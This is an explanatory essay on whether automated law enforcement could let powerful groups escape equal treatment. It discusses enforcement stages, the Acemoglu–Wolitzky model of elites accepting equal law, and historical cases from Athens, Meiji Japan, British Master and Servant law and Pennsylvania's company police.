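# Could automated enforcement make law apply unequally to the powerful?

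## What does equality before the law mean, and where can automation break it?

Equality before the law is the principle that the same rules, enforced with the same likelihood and severity, apply to everyone whatever their power or wealth. The English jurist A. V. Dicey famously expressed it in 1885 as "no man is above the law". The principle allows some differences in treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* notes that officials often need powers that ordinary citizens lack, and extra restrictions to go with them. For example, a police driver may break the speed limit on the way to an emergency, but colleagues should be as likely to ticket that driver for speeding to dinner as they would anyone else.

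Law enforcement has mostly been done by people, such as police officers, inspectors, prosecutors and judges, but software now does a growing part of it. Automated enforcement means software that detects violations, selects cases or imposes sanctions with little or no human decision in each case, such as a speed camera linked to a ticketing system. Automated adjudication means software that decides disputes or liability, or that influences the decision of a human judge or official. Both could change how evenly the law applies to an elite, meaning a group with enough political, economic or coercive power to influence how a state makes or enforces its laws. People disagree about whether the change would be for better or worse, partly because they have different inequalities in mind.

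### Three kinds of inequality

The plainest kind of legal inequality is written into the law itself, when a rule gives a named group a privilege or a burden. Apartheid-era South Africa wrote racial differences into its statutes, so even a judge who applied them perfectly produced unequal results. The philosophical article *Concept, Principle, and Norm* calls the absence of such rules equality *in* the law, and uses equality *before* the law only for how courts, police and ministries apply whatever rules exist. *Equality Before the Law*, a paper in constitutional theory, however, argues that the principle also restricts what legal rules may contain. Gowder, in *The Rule of Law and Equality*, covers both with one requirement, that neither the rules nor officials' use of discretion may draw irrelevant distinctions between people. Automation does not fix a discriminatory statute, since software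 can apply it as reliably as a fair one.

Officials can also enforce equal rules unequally. A law against bribery may apply to everyone while prosecutors bring cases only against the opposition. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought equality before the law added little here, because on his view it requires only legality, meaning that officials apply the law as it is meant to apply. Selective prosecution is a problem for that view. Every case against the opposition may be sound, and the prosecutor may have had lawful authority not to bring the other cases, in which case no single decision misapplies the law. The inequality becomes visible only when someone compares the people who were prosecuted with those who were not.

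*Concept, Principle, and Norm* treats equality before the law as a comparative principle. It defines two cases as alike when a court has the same set of permissible responses to both. Suppose a court adds 25% to some offenders' prison terms. If those offenders planned their crimes, and planning merits the extra time, the court is treating unlike cases differently and nobody has grounds for complaint. If it adds the 25% because of who their parents are, it is treating like cases differently.

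Even where police and prosecutors treat everybody alike, defendants differ in their ability to contest a case. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The American Response to Crime* (1983), a US government overview, lists the quality of the lawyers among the reasons why similar cases end differently. Automation can make a defence more expensive. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes American defendants who wanted to inspect the software in the breathalysers used to incriminate them. Manufacturers and courts often refused, and the few court orders for disclosure usually came after years of costly litigation. A driver who can pay for that litigation therefore has a defence that a poorer driver with the same reading lacks.

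### Why enforcers choose

Discretion is authority, conferred by law, to act on one's own judgment within limits. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, criminal justice officials have it because legislators leave room for judgment in situations they cannot foresee, and because no government has the resources to pursue every violation. In *The Federal Prosecutor*, an address he gave as US Attorney General, Jackson (1940) said that ten times the Justice Department's staff would not be enough to pursue every probable violation of federal law, and that police who strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the driving population on any given morning.

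Jackson worried that a prosecutor who must choose cases can also choose defendants. With enough crimes on the books, the prosecutor can pick a person first and then search for an offence, so that the real crime becomes being unpopular with the governing group.

The same freedom lets an officer send a frightened teenager home with a warning. The U.S. Supreme Court considered both uses of it in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a prisoner sentenced to death relied on a statistical study of capital sentencing in Georgia. Justice Brennan, dissenting, stressed that murder defendants with white victims were more than four times as likely to be sentenced to death as those with black victims. The majority let the sentence stand. It quoted the legal scholar Kenneth Davis, that "the power to be lenient [also] is the power to discriminate", but held that a capital system without leniency would be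 alien to American ideas of justice. It also declined to assume that an unexplained disparity was discriminatory, which shows how hard it is to prove favouritism when officials use the same power to show mercy.

Lawmakers also count on this slack. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that laws carry unstated assumptions of leniency, so perfect enforcement can do harm the drafters never considered. They advise an agency that automates one part of the process to deliberately preserve human judgment, and even inefficiency, in another. This advice poses a risk to equality, because well-connected people can use whatever slack is preserved.

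### From coverage to appeal

Hartzog and colleagues divide automated enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Dividing it further makes it easier to see where people still make choices: coverage, detection, selection, decision, sanction, and appeal or override. Speeding in England and Wales is a useful example of these stages because cameras already do nearly all of the detecting.

Coverage determines which laws a system enforces and which places and people it watches. Automation need not replace the legislators, police chiefs and budget holders who decide which offences merit a camera and where the cameras go. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, reported large differences between police forces in their speeding detection rates for 2021. It suggested that likely reasons included local priorities, money and the availability of detection technology, as well as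 roads and traffic. An exemption list, which makes a system skip certain people or treat them more leniently, can also take effect at this stage.

At the detection stage, a machine replaces the roadside officer, who could see who was driving and wave them on. According to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026), cameras detected 98% of the roughly 2.5 million speeding offences that forces other than London's Metropolitan Police recorded in 2024. Someone still sets the threshold for triggering the camera, and red-light cameras, for instance, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

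Even a rule as simple as a speed limit has to be interpreted before it can be automated. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each independently wrote code to count speeding violations on an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported from the researchers' presentation that turning the rule into code raised unexpected questions, such as whether a minute above the limit is one violation or sixty. A human officer can leave that vague, but a programmer has to choose an answer, which the program then applies to every driver.

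A timing fault in an automated system keeps producing false findings until somebody notices, whereas an officer's misjudgment harms one driver. CIHT's *Speed cameras*, an article from a British transport engineers' institution, cites a BBC report of 2,650 wrongful camera activations since 2021. National Highways, which operates the roads, attributed them to a delay between cameras and variable speed signs. But the fault also leaves records, which National Highways has been using to trace the drivers.

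The next step is selection, because detection can produce more findings than anyone can pursue. Joh (2016), in *The New Surveillance Discretion*, sketches a police analyst who logs in to see which social media posts the software has flagged, and a patrol officer whose body camera triggers an alert about people on a watch list. Software does the detecting and officers choose which alerts to follow up, but whoever wrote the scoring rule or compiled the watch list has already chosen which alerts reach them.

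Software can also decide liability, most easily for an offence like speeding that requires no proof of intent. Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light system that reads the number plate, retrieves the driving record, determines liability by algorithm and mails the citation, with only a cursory human inspection. People are left to decide what counts as proof. Penney and Schneier note that the car's owner is in effect guilty until they name another driver.

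*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) separates proposals to replace judges from proposals to assist them. Software that predicts reoffending already informs parole and detention decisions. A proposal between the two would have software decide cases in the lowest courts and human judges hear appeals. Developers often train legal models on past judgments, so the models may pick up earlier judges' habits, good and bad.

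A computer can print and post a fine without human help, but legislators set the penalties and police often choose among them. In the Home Office figures, 51% of motoring cases ended in driver retraining, 37% in a fixed penalty and 12% in court action. Police have discretion over whether to offer the retraining course.

Unequal treatment can also enter through appeals and overrides, which are human decisions to set aside what an automated system found or recommended. The same forces cancelled 490,272 motoring cases in 2024, about one in seven, and kept the other 2.9 million. A cancellation may correct a mistake or do somebody a favour, and the total does not separate the two. Valvoda and colleagues describe some proposals to replace judges as leaving few or no opportunities to appeal, so people who wanted a different result would have to go to policymakers. That would remove the advantage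 a rich defendant has in court, but it would also make access to policymakers, which elites tend to have, more useful.

### An invented example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 ordinary people and 1,000 members of an elite each break the same rule once. The detector covers all of the ordinary people but only half of the elite, and it catches 90% of the violations it covers in both groups. On review, 95% of the findings against ordinary people are upheld, compared with 40% of those against the elite.

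| Invented figures | Ordinary people | Elite |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under the system's coverage | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detected (90% of those covered) | 900 | 450 |
| Punished after review | 855 | 180 |
| Share of all violators | 85.5% | 18% |

Multiplying the rates at each stage gives the share of violators who are punished, which is 1 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 for ordinary people and 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.18 for the elite. An ordinary violator is 4.75 times as likely to be punished as an elite one, even though the detector is equally accurate for both groups.

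Improving the detector would not make punishment more equal, because its accuracy multiplies both groups' rates and cancels out of the ratio. A perfect detector would raise the rates to 95% for everyone else and 20% for the elite, which is still 4.75 to one, and the gap would grow from 67.5 to 75 percentage points. With the original detector, covering the whole elite would raise its rate to 36%. Giving its cases the same review as everyone else's, with coverage still at half, would raise it to 42.75%. Closing the gap requires both changes. Testing the detector alone would not reveal the gap, because the detector works equally well on both groups.

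The low survival rate on review could come from better lawyers or a few officials reluctant to annoy an important person, even without corruption. The example also leaves out false accusations, differences in penalty size, and any ability the elite may have to hide what it does.

### Incorruptible or obedient

A common intuition is that automated enforcement treats people equally because a machine cannot be bribed and has no friends to favor. A camera photographs the minister's car and the plumber's van alike. Valvoda and colleagues count consistency among the main benefits of legal software, and *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?* (Papadaki, 2025) cites scholars who think a perfected machine-learning process may make less biased decisions. The prosecutors Jackson described had to choose defendants because they could not pursue everybody. If low-cost software can reach everybody, officials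 lose that excuse and would find it harder to justify sparing the minister.

The opposite intuition is that whoever configures the machines controls how they enforce the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares law to a cannon, which cannot dominate anyone unless people cast it, load it and fire it, and the comparison largely applies to software too. Valvoda and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks that would remain even if the technology worked well. A ruler who wants human police to spare his friends and harass his critics needs many officers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or expose the scheme. With automated enforcement, he may need only one administrator to change a setting. The outcome could be what theorists call rule by law, in which a state uses law to control its citizens but avoids letting them use law to control it. Some people might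 still enjoy the rule of law, since Gowder observes that a state can honour it in its dealings with elites but not with the masses.

Both intuitions can be right about the same system. Resistance to bribes matters most in detection and routine decisions, where software replaces an officer who might have looked away. Obedience matters most where people still choose what the system covers, what thresholds it uses and when to override it. The harder disagreement is over those choices. They are fewer than the daily decisions of thousands of officers, which could make them easier for outsiders to watch or easier for an elite to capture. Much depends on whether powerful people would consent to a system that bound them, which economists have tried to model.

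## Why would the powerful ever accept the same law as everyone else?

Almost every known society with rulers has had laws that favoured them. According to *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development* (Wallis, 2022), no society enforced rules that treat everyone the same on a broad scale until the middle of the nineteenth century, when a handful began to. Some elites were stripped of their legal privileges, but others gave them up while they still held most of the political and military power, which is harder to explain.

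*A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2021) models elites who voluntarily accept the same law as everyone else. In the model, an elite can benefit from making its own members punishable. If the law can punish them for shirking, they work harder, which makes cooperation more valuable to everyone. Ordinary people then have more to lose if others stop cooperating with them, so they work harder too, and the elite shares in what they produce. Equal law benefits the elite when this gain is greater than the burden of its own extra work.

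### The pieces of the model

A large population lives through an endless series of periods, and in each one every person decides how much effort to make. Effort stands for any sacrifice that benefits other people. For an ordinary person it might be labour or military service, and for a landowner it might be investment or not robbing the neighbours.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Effort of each ordinary person |
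| y | Effort of each member of the elite |
| α | The elite's share of the population |
| δ | Discount factor: how much people value a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now, from 0 to 1 |
| g | Coercive capacity: the harm the state can impose on an ordinary person who breaks the rules |
| ρ | Elite exposure: the share of that harm that also reaches elites, from 0 (above the law) to 1 (full equality) |

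For Acemoglu and Wolitzky, coercive capacity includes not only soldiers and prisons but also the state's ability to detect rule-breakers, ordinary people's ability to resist punishment by force or through politics, and how harsh a penalty society will tolerate. Exposure can be below 1 because privileges reduce elites' penalties, or because the law applies to elites only for some offences, such as murder but not the mistreatment of servants. If penalties were the same size for both groups, the gap in the previous section's invented example would correspond to a ρ of about 0.21.

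Two functions, fN for ordinary people and fE for elites, turn effort into benefits. More effort always produces more, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Everyone shares the result, so each person receives the same benefit B in every period:

B = (1 − α)fN(x) + αfE(y)

An ordinary person has B − x left after subtracting their own effort, and a member of the elite has B − y.

Everyone would like to enjoy B without working for it, and two threats discourage them. Other people can stop cooperating with a shirker, which takes away what the economists call the carrot, and the state can use the stick of coercive punishment. Suppose an ordinary person stops working. They enjoy other people's work for one more period and then lose it for good, and the state punishes them in every period. As an average per period, that is worth (1 − δ)B − g, whereas carrying on is worth B − x. An ordinary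 person therefore keeps working only if

x ≤ δB + g

Elites make the same comparison but face only a share ρ of the punishment, so their condition is

y ≤ δB + ρg

These two conditions are the model's incentive constraints. The elite chooses x, y and ρ to maximize its own payoff, B − y, while satisfying both. The model also assumes that a higher ρ very slightly lowers the elite's payoff, so the elite never accepts more exposure than it needs.

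An elite with ρ = 0 is above the law but still has to respect custom. If a feudal lord violates custom badly enough, his serfs may run away or rebel.

### Why elites would want to be punishable

The elite benefits from ordinary people's work and does none of it, so it always wants x to be as high as δB + g. If it demanded more, people would stop working and take the punishment. With g fixed, the elite can get more work from them only by raising B, which it can do by working harder itself.

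The effect feeds on itself. One extra unit of benefit makes ordinary people willing to work δ units harder. Their work creates benefits of its own, which draw out further work, and so on in a shrinking series. By adding up the series, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the elite wants to increase its effort until

αfE′(y) + δ(1 − α)fN′(x) = 1

where fE′ and fN′ are the benefits from one more unit of effort. The term αfE′(y) is what elites gain directly from each other's work. The term δ(1 − α)fN′(x) captures the additional work they draw from ordinary people, and it vanishes if nobody cares about the future (δ = 0). The 1 is the cost of a unit of effort.

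The elite may want this much effort as a group and still not get it. Each member would prefer to take it easy while the others work hard, and the fear of losing cooperation will get only δB of effort out of him. To get more, the group needs a way to punish its members, and accepting the law provides one. The elites in this model submit to the law to stop one another from free-riding, not because they care about fairness.

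Proposition 3 of the paper states that the elite's best choice always takes one of three forms:

- Elite domination, with ρ = 0. The fear of losing cooperation already gets as much effort from elites as they collectively want, so punishment would add nothing.
- Partial equality, with ρ between 0 and 1. Elites accept just enough exposure to hold themselves to the effort they want.
- Full equality, with ρ = 1. Elites want at least as much effort from themselves as full exposure can sustain, and they end up working exactly as hard as everyone else.

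Under partial equality, both groups work as hard as the threats against them allow, so x = δB + g and y = δB + ρg. Subtracting gives

x − y = (1 − ρ)g

The gap between how hard the two groups work therefore equals the punishment that elites escape. At full equality, both groups work equally hard, even if they do quite different jobs.

### A worked example

Suppose that effort produces benefits according to f(x) = 2√x for both groups, that δ = 0.2 and that elites make up 40% of the population (α = 0.4). This example doesn't strictly fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which assumes that benefits have an upper limit. Making the function level off at efforts above 1 would meet this assumption without changing any of the figures below.

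| Coercive capacity g | Ordinary effort x | Elite effort y | Exposure ρ | Ordinary payoff | Elite payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.42 | 0.765 | 0.823 |
| 0.20 | 0.437 | 0.239 | 0.01 | 0.747 | 0.945 |
| 0.30 | 0.555 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.720 | 1.048 |

When g is 0.05, the elite chooses full equality, and everyone receives a benefit of 1.00. Someone who stops working loses cooperation worth 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 and suffers a punishment of 0.05. These losses total 0.25, which equals what they gain by avoiding the effort, so nobody would work harder.

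If the same elite put itself above the law, each of its members would put in effort of only 0.185 and end up with 0.741, while each ordinary person would put in 0.235 and end up with 0.691. By moving to full equality, each elite member would lose 0.065 from working harder and gain only 0.056 from the extra work of other elites. But ordinary people would also work harder, which adds 0.018 for each elite member and turns the net loss into a gain of about 0.009. Ordinary people would gain much more, about 0.059 each. In the model, they always do at least as well when the elite chooses its own exposure as they would under elite domination (Proposition 4).

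At g = 0.1, elites choose a ρ of about 0.42. The gap in effort is 0.058, which matches (1 − 0.42) × 0.1. At g = 0.2, they have almost no exposure left. At g = 0.3, elites want an effort of only 0.227 from each other. The fear of losing cooperation would by itself hold them to 0.255, so they have no use for punishment. The gap in effort is then 0.328, larger than g.

### What makes elites more or less willing

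Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider the effect of the state's coercive capacity, g, their most important result (Proposition 5). As g rises, ordinary people work harder and elites accept less exposure to punishment. When the state can frighten people into working hard, further effort from them adds less because returns diminish, so elites have less reason to encourage it by working hard themselves. In the example, full equality lasts until g reaches about 0.062, and elite domination begins at about 0.206. Proposition 5 also has elite effort falling as g rises, but in the example it falls only once elites have begun to exempt themselves. Until then it rises, because a stronger state frightens elites as much as everyone else.

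The calculations so far count only the elite's payoff. Under Proposition 7, exposure rises or stays the same if ordinary people's payoffs also get some weight, as they might after a society extends the vote. The proof assumes that elites keep at least their proportional weight and that ordinary people are not already working more than is efficient. In the example with g = 0.1, giving ordinary people's payoffs a weight of 0.2 and elites' payoffs 0.8 raises ρ from 0.42 to 1.

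A larger elite also accepts more exposure if both groups are equally productive (Proposition 9). This is because more of the benefit from elite work goes to other elites, and fewer ordinary people are available to do the work instead. Again with g = 0.1, an elite of 20% of the population would choose ρ = 0, while an elite of 50% would choose full equality.

Proposition 8 concerns the marginal returns to effort, meaning how much an additional unit of effort achieves. A foreign threat might raise them, because each extra soldier or factory matters more. The elite then wants everyone to work harder, itself included. As cooperation becomes more valuable, its members become more willing to work, but not by as much as the group would like, and greater exposure to punishment makes up the difference. This holds only if average returns do not rise as well. When a country simply becomes more productive,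 privilege also becomes more comfortable, and the elite may be content to keep it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that this contradicts simple theories of modernisation, in which prosperity alone brings equal law.

The example also depends heavily on its assumptions. With these functions, an elite that makes up less than a quarter of the population never accepts any exposure, whatever the value of g, and most historical elites were much smaller. A small elite might still choose equality if its members' work were far more productive than other people's, as the work of generals or factory owners could be. The example also assumes that people value next period's benefits at only a fifth of this period's. If δ were 0.5 or more, the fear of losing cooperation would draw out all the effort the elite wanted, and no elite of any size would accept exposure. So selfish elites can have a reason to choose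 equal law, but the model gives no grounds to expect that most will.

### Athens and Japan

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use ancient Athens to illustrate what happens when coercion weakens. In 594 BC, during a conflict between elite families and other citizens, a wealthy merchant named Solon became archon, the city's chief executive. He abolished debt bondage, made it illegal to make a citizen a serf, gave Athenians easier access to the courts and outlawed the deliberate humiliation of others, including slaves. Cleisthenes, a later reformer from one of the grandest families, introduced ostracism. If at least 6,000 people voted to hold an ostracism, each citizen could write a name on a piece of pottery, and the person named most often went into exile for ten years. Historians know of about 15 victims in the Classical period, all famous statesmen.

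The economists attribute this change to the switch from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons had been so expensive that elites monopolised them, but iron was cheap enough for many ordinary citizens to arm themselves as infantry, known as hoplites. Armed citizens are harder to coerce, so g fell, and the model predicts that elites would then have preferred more equal law. Sparta had iron too, but the state procured the weapons and armed a citizen minority, who ruled over a large population of serfs called helots. Legal equality in Sparta applied only to those citizens.

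The comparison with Sparta suggests that the distribution of weapons mattered more than the metal they were made of, but it covers only two cities, which also differed in other ways. The timing also fits only loosely, since as much as five centuries separate the end of the bronze-age palaces from Solon. Fear of revolt could explain the reforms as well as the model does. Cleisthenes came to power through a mass uprising, so the Athenian elite may have cared more about avoiding another one than about making the city more productive.

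Japan is a better test, because ordinary people there made few demands for legal equality and posed no revolutionary threat. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the samurai had many legal privileges, including the exclusive right to bear arms. In 1853 and 1854 an American fleet under Commodore Matthew Perry forced the country to open to foreign trade. Officials and court nobles who wanted a stronger Japan overthrew the shogunate in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government disarmed the samurai, made some of them police officers and recruited a national army from every class. It lifted the ban on marriage between samurai and commoners and gave farmers legal title to land. The constitution of 1890 introduced due process, freedom of movement and private property for all Japanese, although the country remained an oligarchy.

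In the model's terms, the foreign threat raised the marginal returns to effort. This could explain why the reformers went beyond modernising the army and the tax system. According to the historian Mark Ravina, on whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky draw, the reformers believed a country needed some equality before it could conscript its people and unite them against foreigners.

Two features of the Japanese case fit the model less well. First, the elite in the basic model is a single group that gains from the change, but Marius Jansen, another historian the economists quote, judged that most samurai were "clearly losers". It may be more accurate to say that one part of the Japanese elite imposed equality on another. Second, the reforms created a professional army and a centrally controlled police force, which probably increased the state's coercive capacity. In the model, greater coercive capacity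 makes elites less willing to accept equal law, so the foreign threat must have had the stronger effect, though the economists measure neither effect.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's other examples include Prussia's reforms in the age of Napoleon, the Ottoman Empire's Tanzimat reforms of 1839, and the repeal of Britain's Master and Servant laws, which had let employers prosecute workers for quitting. They use these cases to illustrate the theory, and they leave systematic testing to later research.

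### What the model takes for granted

Acemoglu and Wolitzky simplify their model by assuming that everyone can see exactly how much effort everyone else makes, but powerful people are often good at hiding what they do. If nobody can tell whether a landowner has broken a rule, making him punishable for it will not change how he behaves.

In the model, the state also has no interests of its own and punishes whomever the equilibrium requires. Real officials may take bribes, fear reprisals or belong to the elite themselves. The model's elites commit to equal law in advance, and the state never has to carry out its threat of punishment because the threat keeps everyone obedient. In practice, a member of the elite will eventually commit a crime, and the police will have to decide whether to arrest him.

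Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge this problem. They suggest transferring the means of coercion from elites to specialists, as the Meiji government did when it created a police force, or relying on an independent judiciary and bureaucracy. But they don't explain how those specialists stay impartial, which they call an important question for future work.

Another limitation is that elites cannot choose g. They always gain when it rises, because a greater threat makes ordinary people work harder. In the example, accepting equal law at g = 0.05 is worth about 0.009 to each elite member, while raising g from 0.05 to 0.3 is worth about 0.30. An elite that could easily expand the state's coercive capacity would therefore have a far stronger reason to do so than to submit to the law. The economists mention letting elites choose their coercive capacity as a possible extension.

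### Law among the elite first

Several other theories start with the people and groups that the model leaves out. In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) argue that the state should be treated as a coalition of powerful people who could fight one another at any time, not as a single actor. To keep the peace, the coalition restricts who may trade, own land or form organisations, and its members share the resulting profits, which economists call rents. Fighting would destroy the rents, so each member has a reason to stay peaceful.

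On this view, legal privilege helps to prevent violence. *Why Developing Countries Prove so Resistant to the Rule of Law* uses the same framework to explain why many countries lack the rule of law even though the institutions that support it are well known. Removing the privileges of powerful groups may also remove their reason not to fight.

North and colleagues think that equal law can nevertheless grow from within the coalition. They identify three "doorstep conditions": the rule of law for elites, organisations that outlive their members, and political control of the military. Rule of law for elites requires only that courts apply the rules for each rank without bias, so an earl and a knight may still have different rights. Once these conditions are in place, elites can safely do business with strangers, whereas before they could rely only on people they knew or on their armed patrons.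 Giving more people access to the courts then gives elites more trading partners, so they have a reason to widen access gradually.

The powerful may accept the same law as everyone else without intending to make society more equal. In the 1810s, Massachusetts began taxing bank capital to keep new banks out. The tax soon brought in more than the dividends on the state's own shares in the banks it was protecting. The state sold its shares and let new banks open freely, and by the early 1830s the tax supplied more than half of its revenue.

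This theory and the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model partly agree. Proposition 9 implies that an elite becomes more willing to accept equal law as it grows. An extension of the model divides the elite into dukes, whom nobody can punish, and barons, whom the dukes can punish. Equal law changes the barons' lives less than the dukes', so exposure tends to rise when the barons gain power. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Magna Carta, which English barons forced on King John in 1215. The king addressed it to all the free men of the kingdom, and it even limited the forced labour that landowners could demand of their own serfs.

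The theories differ over how much the elite understands what it is doing. In the model, the elite deliberately chooses equal law, whereas in North and colleagues' account, elites make small changes for other reasons, and many never get far. Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy all seem to have reached the doorstep of an open society without becoming one.

The hoplites fit both theories, but for different reasons. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that citizens with iron weapons were harder to coerce. North and colleagues point out that a city whose defence depends on mass participation has an incentive to give its soldiers political rights. In the model's terms, the second explanation is closer to a rise in the returns to ordinary effort than to a fall in g. The Athenian reforms are compatible with either explanation.

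### Equality that elites did not want

The simplest rival explanation is that elites had no choice. Much of the research on democratisation describes how ordinary citizens won political power from elites, sometimes by making them fear a revolution. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, this research does not focus on whether citizens also gained equality before the law. Their Proposition 7 predicts that they would, so evidence that legal equality followed the vote does not show whether elites were forced to accept it or had come to see an advantage in it. Cases without pressure from below, such as Japan, are more informative.

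Pressure from below also works better in some societies than in others. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama model a ruler facing civic groups whose members may be ordinary citizens or political actors. Political actors can weaken the ruler directly by joining the opposition, while ordinary citizens can only make the country harder to govern, which may eventually persuade political actors to defect. In their model, the groups most likely to win reform have both kinds of member, because the citizens' discontent then reaches people who can act on it.

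Acemoglu and Wolitzky also contrast their theory with North and Weingast's 1989 argument that rulers bind themselves by a constitution so that people will dare to invest. On the simplest reading, a ruler who can seize property more easily has a greater need to make binding promises. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, elites who can punish more severely become less willing to accept equal law. Researchers could test these predictions against each other by studying states whose coercive power changed for outside reasons, such as a new weapon.

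Neither force nor self-interest makes equal law permanent. In the model, an elite that accepted equality when coercion was weak would want its privileges back if coercion became stronger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention that the Roman Republic and medieval Venice took early steps towards equality before the law and reversed them after economic and political inequality increased.

### Citizens who punish together

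If elites may change their minds, somebody has to be able to punish them when they break the law. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, gives this role to citizens. Officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, as it is when enough citizens would react together to a violation. Getting citizens to act together is difficult. A ruler who takes land from one group can leave its neighbours alone or give them a share, so they have little reason to risk a fight for the victims. A constitution can help if it gives different groups a common idea of what counts as a violation.

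*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) develops this reasoning with a model of two buyers and a seller. The seller can cheat either buyer, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to trade for a period. Only a boycott by both buyers will deter the seller. The buyers have different private opinions about what counts as cheating, so they need a public institution, such as a court, to tell them when to boycott.

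Boycotting is costly, so each buyer will join in only if the court's rulings protect that buyer often enough to justify the cost. If the court systematically favoured one buyer, the other would stop joining boycotts and the seller could cheat them both. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a legal order of this kind has to abolish systems of privilege, because such systems are unlikely to win everyone's support. They point out that ancient Athens had a substantial legal order without any specialised enforcement agency. They also doubt that the rule of law is feasible where the only enforcer is a state agency with a monopoly on force.

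Here, the law has to treat people equally because enforcing it requires their help, whereas in the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model the elite accepts equal law to get more effort out of everyone, itself included. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that, by this reasoning, the law need only protect people whose help is essential. If one buyer's boycott were enough to deter the seller, the court could safely ignore the other buyer. Similarly, an elite that can rely on a small, loyal force needs far fewer people's cooperation than one that depends on its citizens to enforce the law, so it has less reason to treat the rest as equals.

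## How did the powerful control enforcement before computers?

The state in the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model has no interests of its own, but real enforcers have employers, neighbours and bills to pay. Powerful people have often used these ties to capture enforcement, that is, to steer it away from themselves or turn it on others. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, they did this by filling the magistrates' benches, putting police on company payrolls, paying officials by results and outspending their opponents in court.

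### Employers on the bench

Until 1875, a British worker who quit before the end of a contract committed a crime, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim, usually for unpaid wages. The Master and Servant Act of 1823 covered most manual workers and allowed a magistrate to imprison them for up to three months. Parliament had written this inequality into the law, and employers also had an advantage in how magistrates enforced it.

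The employer decided whether to prosecute. The case usually went to local magistrates, most of them unpaid men of property appointed by the Lord Chancellor. Naidu and Yuchtman's *Web Appendix to "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* cites a potters' newspaper that complained in 1844 that manufacturers had "nearly wholly filled" the benches. Even when an employer did not hear his own case, the magistrate who did might own a similar business. A parliamentary committee acknowledged in 1866 that the proceedings were unequal, especially in mining.

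Employers in England and Wales prosecuted workers roughly 10,000 times a year between 1858 and 1875. To find out why, Naidu and Yuchtman classified several hundred cases from 60 districts. In the median district, about 70% of the cases were against workers who had left their jobs early. More than half of the districts had no cases about poor work, and cases about strikes were even rarer.

Employers also prosecuted more when workers had better offers elsewhere. Naidu and Yuchtman estimate that in coal counties, a 10% rise in the price of coal was associated with three or four more prosecutions per district each year. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all of Naidu and Yuchtman's regression tables. This supports the calculations, but not necessarily the interpretation.

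Only about 10% of prosecutions ended directly in prison or whipping, and about 20% in a fine. Most of the rest ended in an order to go back to work or some other mild outcome. But employers often wanted the worker back, and the threat of prison made the order effective. In *Unwin v. Clarke* (1866), a workman had served a prison sentence for leaving a two-year contract and then refused to return. The local magistrates dismissed a second charge because he honestly believed that prison had ended the contract. A higher court rejected this lenient reading of the law and ruled that they could convict him again.

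Workers resisted these laws with some success even before most of them could vote. In 1844 they held dozens of meetings and petitioned Parliament against a bill to extend the 1823 Act, and the bill failed. A reform in 1867 made fines the standard penalty, but magistrates could still order people back to work and imprison those who couldn't pay, so Naidu and Yuchtman are unsure how much the reform changed. Parliament finally made breach of contract a civil matter in 1875, eight years after giving many urban working men the vote. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Britain to illustrate how limits on coercion can lead elites to accept equal law, but the British elite also faced decades of organised protest and then a new group of voters.

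### Police on the company payroll

An 1866 Pennsylvania law let coal companies choose and pay their own police, who had the same powers as Philadelphia policemen. Each officer needed a commission from the governor, who could refuse it or revoke it at any time. Woodruff (1926), then the state's attorney general, argued in his opinion *Coal & Iron Police* that the legislature had foreseen that such a force could become oppressive. He advised that the governor could revoke every commission if the public welfare required it.

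The companies wanted their own force partly because local police sometimes sympathised with strikers, according to History Matters, a US history education site. Company officials commanded the officers, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, a labour history project. In 1902, the year of a long strike in the hard-coal fields, the governor granted 4,512 private police commissions.

President Theodore Roosevelt appointed the Anthracite Coal Strike Commission to settle that dispute. In its 1903 report, the commission found that the officers were generally men of good character, but that they were "really the employees of the coal companies" and so did not get the respect due to officers of the law. It blamed their presence for many of the disturbances during the strike and recommended that counties or the state appoint and pay the police instead.

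Pennsylvania created a state police force in 1905 but let companies keep their own. According to History Matters, the publicly paid state police were no less pro-management than the company police during a 1910 strike at Bethlehem Steel, and they were more brutal.

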